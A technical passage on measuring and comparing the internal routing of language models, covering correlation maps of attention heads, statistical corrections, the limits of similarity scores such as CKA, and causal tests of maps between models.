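Neighbouring tokens are not independent, however, so 100,000 tokens contain less information than the formula assumes. *Empirical Comparison of Sources of Variation for FMRI Connectivity Analysis* corrects for this in brain scans by multiplying N by (1 − a²)/(1 + a²), where a is the correlation between one sample and the next. If a is 0.7 for both heads, 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 34,000 independent ones, and Z falls to 1.8.

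Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, demonstrated this error by correlating the activity of a brain region in one person with 114 regions in a different person, so any relationship was due to chance. Without correction, about 35% of the correlations were significant, compared with 2.6% after their correction. The size of the correction varied considerably between pairs of regions, so a single adjusted N would not be right for a whole map.

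The formula also assumes that the two correlations come from separate samples, but here both models read the same text. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, discuss the equivalent case of one group of people measured before and after a treatment. This case requires a different test, such as Steiger's, which accounts for the correlations among all four variables (here, two heads in each of two models). A fine-tuned model's sampling errors will usually resemble those of its base. If the errors in the two estimates correlate at 0.9, the formula for separate samples overstates the uncertainty of their difference about threefold, so the test misses real changes. Dependence between tokens has the opposite effect and makes the test too lenient, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

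Resampling whole texts is probably the simplest way to handle both. The researcher draws texts at random with replacement, recomputes both models' maps from the same draw, and repeats this many times to see how much each difference between them varies. This keeps nearby tokens together and the two models' activations on each text paired.

Testing this many entries still produces too many false positives. If 40 of the 10,296 entries had really changed and the test found all of them, the about 500 false positives expected at the 5% level would still make up over 90% of the flagged entries. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) raises the threshold for Z from 1.96 to about 4.57.

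Showing that two models differ requires testing the difference, not just comparing their thresholded maps. Diedenhofen and Musch warn against inferring that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. A link that appears in only one map may be just above the threshold there and just below it in the other.

A researcher can also test whether the two maps differ anywhere. *Testing for equal correlation matrices with application to paired gene expression data* (2018) summarizes the differences between the Fisher-transformed entries in three ways: their average square, the largest difference, and the sum of those above a threshold. The largest difference should be best at detecting a few big changes, and the average square at detecting many small ones. Ordinary permutation of the samples does not work here either, because the data are paired.

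### Preserved structure with changed pathways

If two maps have the same mean x̄ and the same variance, the formula for their agreement simplifies to

r = 1 − Σ (xᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² / ( 2 Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄)² ).

Suppose the 10,296 entries for GPT-2 small have a standard deviation of 0.2. Their squared deviations from the mean then add up to about 412. Now take 20 pairs of entries whose values differ by 0.4 and exchange the values within each pair. The mean and variance stay the same, but 40 entries have changed by 0.4, which is often the difference between a strong correlation and a weak one. The squared differences add up to 6.4, so

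r = 1 − 6.4/824 ≈ 0.992.

About one entry in 20 would have to change by this much for r to fall to 0.9. A single pathway involves far fewer entries. The four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in the indirect-object circuit form 12 pairs, and if all 12 correlations fell by 0.4, r would still be about 0.998.

Communities and total strengths may not reveal the changes either. Suppose four heads in one community have correlations of 0.5 between A and B and between C and D, but 0.1 between A and C and between B and D. If the high and low values are swapped, each head gains 0.4 with one partner and loses 0.4 with another. Its total strength stays the same, and so does the modularity of the existing communities. Ten such groups would account for all 40 changed entries.

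"Preserved global structure with changed pathways" therefore needs a stricter definition than a high r and a list of differences. The global structure is preserved if the two maps agree almost as well as two maps of the same model made from different texts, and clearly better than maps of independently trained models. This comparison should exclude entries that match by construction and subtract the average of each layer-by-layer block. An entry has changed if it differs between the models by more than it varies between texts, after correction for the number of tests, and the difference recurs on new text. Because the entries are correlations, only an intervention can establish that a pathway changed.

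Brain studies have found a similar mix of a stable overall pattern and local differences. *An atlas of trait associations* compared average brain maps from people at rest and during a task, using scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The maps correlated at 0.754, but connections in some areas, including the default mode network, differed in complicated ways. At that correlation, a typical entry could still differ by 0.7 standard deviations between two maps with equal mean and variance. *Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands* (Kieliba, Madugula and colleagues, 2019) also found a consistent large-scale pattern in participants scanned during continuous tasks.

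Comparing the average activity of components would give even weaker evidence. Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states* that many different networks can produce the same pattern of activity.

### Parts that match by construction

Shared parts can guarantee some agreement between two models before any measurement. Suppose a researcher freezes the embeddings and layers 0 to 5 of GPT-2 small, including their MLP blocks, and fine-tunes the rest. On the same text, the first 72 heads produce identical activations in both models, so the 2,556 correlations among them, about 25% of the map, must match exactly.

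These pairs should have a separate score, because including them raises the agreement of the whole map. If they have the same mean and variance as the other 7,740 pairs,

r = 0.248 + 0.752 · r′,

where r′ is the agreement among the other pairs. An overall r of 0.70 then corresponds to an r′ of only 0.60, and r would be about 0.25 even if the other pairs had nothing in common. When the researcher trains only the last layer, 84% of the pairs match by construction.

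Of the remaining 7,740 pairs, 5,184 combine a frozen head with a trainable one. Their correlations can differ between the two models, even though the frozen head's activations are identical in both. Suppose a trainable head correlated at 0.5 with a frozen head before fine-tuning, and its new activity correlates at 0.95 with its old activity. Its new correlation with the frozen head could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.75. A head can therefore behave almost as before on most tokens while some of its entries on the map change substantially.

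A head with frozen weights is guaranteed to match across the two models only if everything that feeds it is also the same. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices frozen, but an adapter in layer 0 can change the input to every later layer. The lowest layer that contains a trained part therefore determines how much of the map to score separately.

### Rival explanations

Suppose two maps have a correlation of 0.99 and 40 entries appear to differ. Real rerouting could explain this, but there are at least four other possible explanations. One of them, architecture, concerns the preserved pattern, and the others concern the changed entries.

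| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Map each model on two halves of the text | Entries differ as much between halves as between models |
| Architecture alone | Map untrained models and independently trained seeds | Their maps show the same overall pattern |
| Same route, altered signal strength | Compare variances, then add the same vector to head A's output in both models | Variances differ, but head B responds equally |
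| Changed common input | Replace the stream below both heads with the other model's | The other model's correlation returns |
| Real rerouting | Add the same vector to head A's output, holding head B's other inputs fixed | Head B responds differently in the two models |

Sampling noise limits how closely two maps can agree, and using more text reduces it. With 1,000 effectively independent tokens and a true spread of 0.2 between entries, two maps of the same model from different texts would correlate at about 0.976. This is lower than the 0.992 produced by the 40 exchanged entries, so noise could hide all of them. With 10,000 such tokens, the expected correlation rises to about 0.998, and the changes would be easier to detect.

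Splitting the text in half and computing a map from each half measures this limit. If one model's two maps correlate at 0.95 and the other's at 0.93, two models with identical true maps should correlate at about √(0.95 × 0.93) = 0.94. The comparison between models should then use a different half for each, because noise from a shared text raises their agreement. Running one model twice on the same text gives essentially the same activations, so it doesn't provide a useful baseline.

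Repeat measurements can also differ for reasons other than sampling noise. *Investigations into within- and between-subject resting-state amplitude variations* compared two brain scans taken of the same people on the same day. Many connections differed significantly, even after a Bonferroni correction, and the paper links these differences to changes in signal amplitude.

An untrained model controls only for architecture, whereas independently trained models also share whatever most training produces. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open-weight models on 2,048 web texts. For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. For one text, seven of the ten were the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Layers at similar proportional depths tended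 to have more of these texts in common than other layers did, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

Wolfram and Schein compared the geometry of activations, not routing, but they showed that independently trained models can have similar overall patterns. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) likewise cautions that models without a common origin may also have similar representations. A preserved overall pattern is therefore weak evidence of preserved routing unless the two models are more similar than independently trained models are.

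Some measures do separate related models from independent ones. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) divided each model's neurons into 64 networks that tend to be active together. They then correlated the networks' activity between models over ten texts and kept the highest of the 4,096 correlations. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch on other data, scored 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version. A high score is good evidence of common origin, but one well-preserved network is enough to produce it, even if the other 63 have changed.

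Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to the training's purpose. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends placebo controls to separate specific effects from general drift. For a model fine-tuned on medical questions, the control could be the same base model trained for the same number of steps on unrelated text. If the same 40 entries changed in both models, the medical content of the training would be a poor explanation for those changes.

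**Altered signal strength.** Doubling everything a head writes leaves all its correlations unchanged, because the Pearson formula divides by the spread. But a head usually responds to several features, and strengthening only one of them can change its correlations. Duff, Makin and colleagues (2018), in *Disambiguating brain functional connectivity*, simulated two signals with a correlation of 0.58 and then added new signals that raised both standard deviations by 20%. When the additions were unrelated to each other and to the existing signals, the correlation fell to 0.40, as one would expect from

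0.58 / (1.2 × 1.2) = 0.40.

When Duff and colleagues added a common signal to both, the average correlation rose to between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on how the added signal related to the existing ones. Neither change required a new connection.

These additions also change the variances, so researchers can test for them. Duff and colleagues calculate the range of correlations that the observed variances could explain, allowing for sampling error. They applied the method to scans of 15 people at rest and during visual and finger-tapping tasks, and found that added or removed signals could explain most of the significant changes in correlation. One exception was the increased correlation between the cerebellum and motor areas during finger tapping, which came with little change in variance. The test can rule out a simple change in signal strength, but even when such a change could explain a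 correlation, the actual cause may be different. To check, a researcher can add the same small vector to head A's output in both models and see whether head B responds equally.

Two heads can become more correlated because an earlier component has started sending both the same information. *From correlation to communication* (Yu, Gratton and Smith, 2023) uses both correlation and variance to estimate how much of a change in brain maps comes from the rest of the network and how much from the connection between two regions.

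The largest change in correlation can occur between two components whose own connection did not change. In the three-region simulation in *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, increasing the influence of region 1 on region 2 from zero to one raised their correlation by 0.51. It raised the correlation between regions 2 and 3 by 0.78, although the connection between them stayed the same. A researcher who ranks pairs of heads by how much their correlation changed could therefore pick the wrong pathway.

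In a transformer, the researcher can replace the residual stream below both heads with the other model's stream on the same text. If the heads' correlation then matches the other model's, the difference comes from earlier layers. If the difference remains, it arises between that point and the heads' outputs, possibly in a component between the two heads. The researcher can then isolate the direct connection from head A to head B by changing A's output while holding B's other inputs fixed. If B responds differently in the two models to the same change in A, the connection itself has changed for that input, even if the overall maps look alike.

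## What similarity scores between representations measure

Researchers often compare two models by computing a similarity score, a single number that measures how similar two sets of activations are on the same inputs. Computing the score does not require matching individual components between the models, so researchers can use it even when the models have different widths. For the same reason, the score gives little information about routing, because two models can have a perfect score even if different components produce their outputs.

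### Comparing inputs instead of components

A model's activations form a table X with one row per input and one column per unit. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the last token of 1,000 prompts, the table has 1,000 rows and 768 columns. A correlation map compares the columns, so it has 768 × 768 entries. Most similarity scores compare the rows, using the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are high for pairs of prompts that the model represents alike. A model with 4,096 units in its residual stream gives a matrix of the same size on the same prompts, so a researcher can compare the two matrices entry by entry.

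Two models can have identical similarities between inputs (the rows of X) but different correlations between units (the columns). For example, if a model has two uncorrelated units, a with variance 4 and b with variance 1, rotating its activations by 45 degrees gives the units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which have a correlation of 0.6. The rotation changes the correlations between units but leaves XXᵀ the same, because it preserves all distances and angles between inputs.

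Two models' correlation maps can also match exactly when the models respond to entirely different features. If the second model's two units respond to other features, c and d, and all four features are uncorrelated, both maps show a correlation of 0.

### Linear CKA

The most common score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two models, with the mean of each column subtracted, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

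CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses the first form, which compares pairs of inputs. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses the second, which adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one model and every unit in the other. CKA is 1 if K and L are proportional, and 0 if no unit in one model correlates with any unit in the other.

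Rotating either table or multiplying it by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that CKA, unlike scores based on canonical correlation, could identify the same layer in copies of a network trained from different random weights.

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If two models share a signal a, and each also has a weaker signal of its own with 1% of the variance of a, their CKA is 0.9999. One model's weaker signal might mark which name occurs twice in the indirect-object task, and the other model, lacking that signal, could fail the task completely. CKA can also be low when two sets of activations contain the same information. If 768 uncorrelated directions have equal variance, stretching one of them far enough lowers the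 CKA between the original and stretched activations to about 1/√768, or 0.04, even though each set can be computed exactly from the other.

The residual stream also raises CKA between models that share layers. Suppose two models have the same frozen early layers, whose output makes up 90% of the variance in the final stream, and their later layers write unrelated vectors. If both parts vary equally in all directions, CKA at the final layer is 0.9², or 0.81. Scores computed on the outputs of individual components avoid this problem. A high score between two layers of one model is also weak evidence that the layers in between did nothing. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA shows only that two layers preserve similar geometry, not that one copies the other.

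Small samples inflate the score. For two unrelated tables, each with n inputs and p independent units of equal variance, CKA averages about p/(n + p). With 768 units, that is 0.79 for 200 inputs and still 0.07 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) both warn about it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists and propose a related distance that can be estimated without bias. A researcher can also shuffle the rows of one table, so that its inputs no longer match the other's, and see how high the score remains.

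### Other scores and what they ignore

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two sets of distances, often by rank. Canonical-correlation scores average the correlations between the best-matching pairs of directions in the two models. A variant called SVCCA first discards directions with little variance.

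Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation of one table onto the other,

min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

for two tables of the same width. Linear prediction instead fits any matrix W that predicts Y from X. Its score is

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²,

again with column means subtracted. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | What can differ at a perfect score |
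|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Which units carry each signal |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Rotation, uniform scaling | The same, and exact distances if the score uses ranks |
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | The same, and the strength of each signal |
| Procrustes distance | The same rotation of both tables, or any rotation of one | Which units carry each signal |
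| Linear prediction | Any invertible linear map of the predicting table | The same, the strength of each signal, and anything extra in the predicting model |

SVCCA is only partly an exception to the table's third row. Its first step keeps some directions and drops others, and stretching a direction can change whether it is kept. The score is therefore unaffected only by maps that don't change which directions are kept.

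Reordering units is a special case of rotation. If fine-tuning made two heads in one layer swap functions, no score in the table would change when computed over the outputs of all the layer's heads, and the stream after that layer would also be the same. Missing the swap hardly matters when comparing independently trained models, whose head numbers are arbitrary, but between a base model and its fine-tuned version the swap would be a change in routing.

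Models that share parts allow stricter comparisons. A researcher can score each head separately, which would reveal the exchange of functions between heads. They can also compare the two streams coordinate by coordinate, without rotation. If the streams differ on this comparison but match closely after a Procrustes rotation, the fine-tuned model may represent much the same things in different directions.

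In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether row-based scores miss changes in the columns. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra penalty that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Both versions were about 98.5% accurate. To compare how the units were organised, they treated each unit as a point defined by its responses to the inputs and measured how well the resulting clouds of points matched in shape.

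| Average over 20 seeds, compared with ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The networks with specialised units also had more connections between units that preferred the same digit, and they performed slightly worse on blurred images. Some other differences were small. For example, a measure of how widely the units' contributions spread across digits fell by only about 3%. Because the experiment changed the units on purpose, it shows what row-based scores can miss, but not how often they miss it in ordinary training. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a small random sample of neurons was enough to bring CKA and RSA close to their maximum. Most of the remaining neurons could presumably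 be organised differently without much effect on either score.

### Same output, different hidden layer

A network with two linear layers is simple enough to show exactly how the output, the hidden layer and the pathways can change independently. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and h = W₁x is the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so inserting Q and its inverse between the layers changes the hidden layer to Qh and leaves every output the same. The similarity of two inputs in the hidden layer changes from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. These are equal for all hidden vectors only if QᵀQ is the identity, that is, if Q is a rotation or reflection.

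Here are four such networks, each with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, that have variance 1. The readout W₂ is the set of weights from the two hidden units to the output.

| Network | Hidden units | Readout | Output | CKA with original | Correlation between units | Output after ablating unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x₁ and x₂ | 1, 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| Rotated | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | √2, 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
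| Sheared | x₁ and x₁ + x₂ | 0, 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 |
| New readout | x₁ and x₂ | 1, −1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0 | x₁ |

In the original network, half of the output passes through unit 2. In the rotated network, none of it does, but only the ablation shows this change. The output, CKA and the correlation map stay the same. In the sheared network, the whole output passes through unit 2, and CKA falls to 0.80, but canonical correlation and linear prediction give perfect scores. The last network has the same hidden layer as the original, but the two networks' outputs are uncorrelated.

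*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task with the lowest possible error. If the only requirement is to solve the task, the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one solution, the hidden representations of the inputs form the outline of an elephant. If the weights must also be small, or the activations and readout must both be small, all solutions meeting the same requirement have the same similarity matrix. Their hidden layers can still differ by a rotation, which is enough to change which units affect the output.

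Solutions with small activations and a small readout are also least affected by random changes to the weights. By contrast, resistance to noise in the inputs does not determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights could explain why separate networks often have similar representations. When they predicted one hidden layer from another, R² depended mainly on which types of solution they compared, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

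Some nonlinear networks have the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 inputs into a picture of two elephants. This did not change the network's predicted label for any training image. Because they produced the arrangement deliberately, it shows what is possible but is little evidence of what training normally produces.

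A nonlinearity can limit the freedom to rotate. A ReLU unit outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through, so its response bends at zero. If the hidden layers of two networks differ by a rotation, their units' responses bend at different inputs, and the next layers will generally not be linear maps of each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this in *Contravariance Theory* to prove that if two networks match exactly up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, the units the task uses in the earlier layer must match one to one. For example, if a task requires at least 600 of that layer's 768 units, at least 78% of them must match.

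This result applies best to networks with few spare units and a hard task. A large language model may have many spare units for any one task. Its activations will also match another model's only approximately, although Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions of the result too. The argument also requires a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. MLP neurons have one, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not, so a rotation is still possible there.

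### Does a similar representation guarantee a similar function?

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but that two representations can be functionally similar without being representationally similar. The first result appears to conflict with the work of Braun and colleagues, whose networks can have identical hidden layers and different functions, mainly because the two papers define both kinds of similarity differently.

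Let X now stand for the input, Y for the correct answer to a task, and Z₁ and Z₂ for two representations of X. For Almudévar and Ortega, the representations are functionally similar if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y when Z₁ is already known. They are representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y. Since the answer to a task depends only on the input, two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse fails because a task may need only part of the input. If the task is to name a digit, one representation can keep the digit's colour and another can discard it.

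| | Almudévar and Ortega | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | An ideal readout could get the same information about the task from both | The networks give the same output |
| Same representation | Both contain the same information about the input | Both have the same similarity matrix |
| Sheared hidden layer | Same representation | Different representation |
| New readout, same hidden layer | Same function | Different function |

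The network with a new readout is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. Its hidden layer still contains everything needed to compute x₁ + x₂, even though its readout computes x₁ − x₂. Someone studying routing usually wants to know what the model does with the information, so the definition Braun and colleagues use is more relevant. According to both papers, two networks can perform the same task with different representations.

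Almudévar and Ortega also define a practical version that limits which maps a readout may use. The sheared hidden layer counts as the same representation as the original if any linear map is allowed, but not if only rotations and uniform scaling are. This version of the theorem requires that applying two allowed maps in sequence also gives an allowed map, and that each representation can be recovered from the other without loss. A CKA of 0.9999 does not meet the second condition, because the missing 1% of variance in the earlier example could be the signal that the task depends on.

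Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 image models by stitching pairs of them together. They passed the output of one model's hidden layer through a small trained map into the later layers of another model, then compared the stitched model's accuracy with that of the second model on its own. Across 12,459 pairs of layers, stitching almost always preserved at least 95% of the accuracy when the representations were nearly identical by their measure. It also often worked when the representations were less similar. Stitching sometimes succeeded in one direction but failed in the other, so they recommend testing both.

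One measure of representational similarity is how well one representation can predict the other after a rotation and scaling. CKA tracked this measure closely across fully connected networks, with an R² of 0.937, compared with 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. This supports using CKA as a quick approximation to linear recoverability in those networks. The comparison did not include transformers. A stitched model with the same accuracy could also make different mistakes or reach its answers through different components.

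### Exposing a false map between models

CKA cannot establish whether a particular map from one model's activations to another's is correct, because its formula contains no map. A researcher may need to know this to find, for example, which direction in one model corresponds to a known direction in the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates the problem on four pairs of layers from Pythia models of different sizes. The paper fits a linear map between the residual streams on half of 240 text passages and scores it on the other half. It then tests false maps, including the fitted map followed by a random rotation.

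The causal test of a map added the difference between two of model A's activations to model A's stream at one position. It then put the same difference through the map and added the result to model B's stream. If the map is correct, both models' predictions for the next token should change in similar ways. The causal score is the correlation between these changes, after subtracting the average effect over many such differences.

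| Map (median over four pairs of layers) | R² on held-out text | CKA | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map with random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The rotation should give an R² near −1, because the rotated predictions vary about as much as the true activations but are unrelated to them, so their squared error is about twice that of always predicting the average. The rotated map's failure can therefore be detected from R² without any intervention. The same is not true of the map fitted on disjoint text, which predicts activations fairly well but transfers none of the causal effect.

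Twelve of 20 false maps passed a rule that accepted any map with R² or CKA above 0.5. The causal test rejected all 20 and accepted the fitted map for all four pairs of layers. It also separated true from false maps in protein models. CKA was mathematically guaranteed to stay unchanged, so the intervention's success is the more informative result. The language models had at most 410 million parameters, and the test requires two models with the same output vocabulary.

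A base model and its fine-tuned version normally meet that condition, and the obvious map to test is the identity, which means adding the same vector to both. If their predictions change in the same way, the two models use that direction similarly from the layer where it was added onwards, though their later components could still pass the effect to the output by different pathways.

### Bounds on shared mechanisms

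Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to relate representations to mechanisms mathematically. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal account of how a model performs a task, and an implementation as any circuit that the account describes correctly. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance between two interpretations, d_interp, is the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

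Their representational distance, d_repr, is the error in predicting one model's hidden layers linearly from the other's, in whichever direction is worse. It gives an upper bound,

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,

and a lower bound,

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1).

κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can vary, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representations. Each δ bounds how far a model's layers can be from a linear map of its output, and how far its output can be from a linear map of its layers. Δ bounds the difference between the two models' outputs, and λ bounds how much a small change in a circuit can change its representations.

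Similar representations do not prove a common mechanism, even given the upper bound. If d_repr and all the error terms are 0, the interpretations can still be as far apart as κ₁ + κ₂. A vague interpretation, such as "the model outputs the name that occurs once", has many different implementations, so its κ is large.

The lower bound is never above zero, so it adds nothing to the fact that a distance cannot be negative. A lemma in the same paper shows that under these assumptions d_repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, because both models' layers can be predicted from outputs that are themselves nearly the same. The numerator of the bound is therefore never positive. The lemma also assumes that every layer, including the earliest, is nearly a linear function of the output, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

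The paper's empirical test is probably its more useful part. Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by changing components that do not matter for the task, then check whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. Their score, congruity, is 1 if the variant and the other model are each closer half the time, as expected for two models with the same mechanism, and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

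The first test of congruity used 600 small transformers that all detect, with at least 96% accuracy, whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity distinguished mechanisms that accuracy could not.

On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, either of which could lower congruity even if the mechanisms were the same. The test also relied on those studies to identify which heads were outside the circuit, so this comparison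 of representations depended on interventions.

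## What correlation maps of language models have found

Li and colleagues made correlation maps of every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They first tested the method on known relationships between heads. Other researchers have correlated single neurons or compared activity between models with a common origin.

### Recovering known relationships between heads

Each group of four heads in Llama-3.1-8B uses the same key and value matrices. Before collecting any data from the model, Li and colleagues wrote down a prediction that the activity of heads in the same group would therefore be related. They then recorded the heads' activity on about 49,000 tokens of the Pile. The absolute partial correlation averaged 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. When they shuffled heads between groups, the two averages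 almost always differed by no more than 0.01.

The communities matched the groups less closely. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads (3.2 of four) were in the group's most common community, compared with 68.5% (2.7 of four) after shuffling. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the size of the communities, which are large enough to contain most of any four heads in a layer.

Li and colleagues think the difference in correlation is informative because each head has its own query and output matrices, so heads in a group could have behaved differently. But the difference may not depend on training. Attention weights in an untrained model are nearly even, so four heads with the same value matrix would average almost the same vectors, and the lengths of their outputs should rise and fall together. The paper's untrained control is a copy of GPT-2 small, whose heads share no matrices, so it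 can't show whether the difference depends on training.

In GPT-2 small, they tested whether heads that are active together on ordinary text belong to the same class in the indirect-object circuit. The table compares their results with a grouping of the circuit's 26 heads based only on layer.

| Grouping | NMI with the seven classes | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Communities from plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
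| Communities from partial correlations | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Communities in an untrained model | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, shuffled class labels (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Three blocks of four layers each | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The communities match the classes better than chance, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006. But dividing the model into three blocks of layers does better on both measures, and chance would give that division an NMI of only about 0.2. The published scores therefore don't show that the correlations add any information beyond a head's layer.

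The untrained model is also a poor baseline for these two scores. Its NMI is lower than that of shuffled labels but its purity is slightly higher, as one would expect if it had fewer and larger communities.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but their correlation maps look very different. The models differ in the balance between correlations within and across layers, and in the connections in their weights. Li and colleagues conclude that these differences come mainly from how the models were trained.

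This conclusion is plausible, but the data don't establish it. With only one copy of each model, the comparison can't separate the effects of the training recipe and the random starting weights. The architectures also differ in a way that affects routing. In GPT-2, a head can affect the MLP block in its own layer, but in Pythia it can't, because a layer's attention heads and MLP block run in parallel.

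### Why connections in the weights predict activity poorly

Li and colleagues also made a map from the weights alone. For head A and a head B in a later layer, they multiply the matrices A uses to write by the matrices B uses to read:

SC_Q = ‖V_A O_A · Q_B K_Bᵀ‖
SC_K = ‖V_A O_A · K_B Q_Bᵀ‖
SC_V = ‖V_A O_A · V_B O_B‖

Q, K, V and O are the heads' query, key, value and output matrices. The three numbers measure how strongly A's output could enter B's queries, keys and values, and their sum is the structural connectivity from A to B.

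In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between structural connectivity and joint activity is only 0.075 across all pairs, but it is higher in the first third of the layers (0.173) than in the last third (0.011). It also falls between the first and last thirds in Pythia-160M, from 0.40 to −0.07, whereas in GPT-2 small it is 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. Across all pairs, the correlation is close to zero in both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. Even the highest value, 0.40, means that structural connectivity accounts for only 16% of the variation in activity correlations.

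One likely reason for this weak agreement is scale. Doubling a head's output matrix doubles its structural connectivity to every later head, but a Pearson correlation does not depend on the scale of either variable. The largest connection in trained GPT-2 small is about 100,000 times as strong as the largest in the untrained copy, so a few extreme pairs may dominate the comparison. The coupling coefficient that Wang uses avoids this problem because it divides by the size of both matrices.

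A component can also influence a head without changing the length of the head's output, which is all the activity map records. For example, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, but not necessarily the length of their output. A strong connection may also carry no signal on a given text.

Conversely, heads can be active together without being connected, which is common within a layer. The comparison leaves these pairs out because their structural connectivity is zero.

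Notable connections in the weights are common. Wang found that 70% to 89% of head pairs in seven models overlap significantly more or less than chance, compared with about 5% expected for random orientations. In Pythia, the pairs with unusually little overlap developed later in training than the strongly coupled ones.

Weight maps can still identify heads that work together. One of Wang's weight-based communities contains all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. A weak correlation with activity is therefore not a reason to dismiss a weight map, because weight maps and activity maps measure different things.

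### Correlations between single neurons

Zheng and colleagues mapped one layer's neurons (the coordinates of its hidden state) separately for each of about 10,000 web texts. They trained small models to predict each text's perplexity, which is higher when the language model predicts the text poorly. On held-out texts, the maps explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 39% to 43% for the activations. Maps with only 1% of the connections still explained more than 60%.

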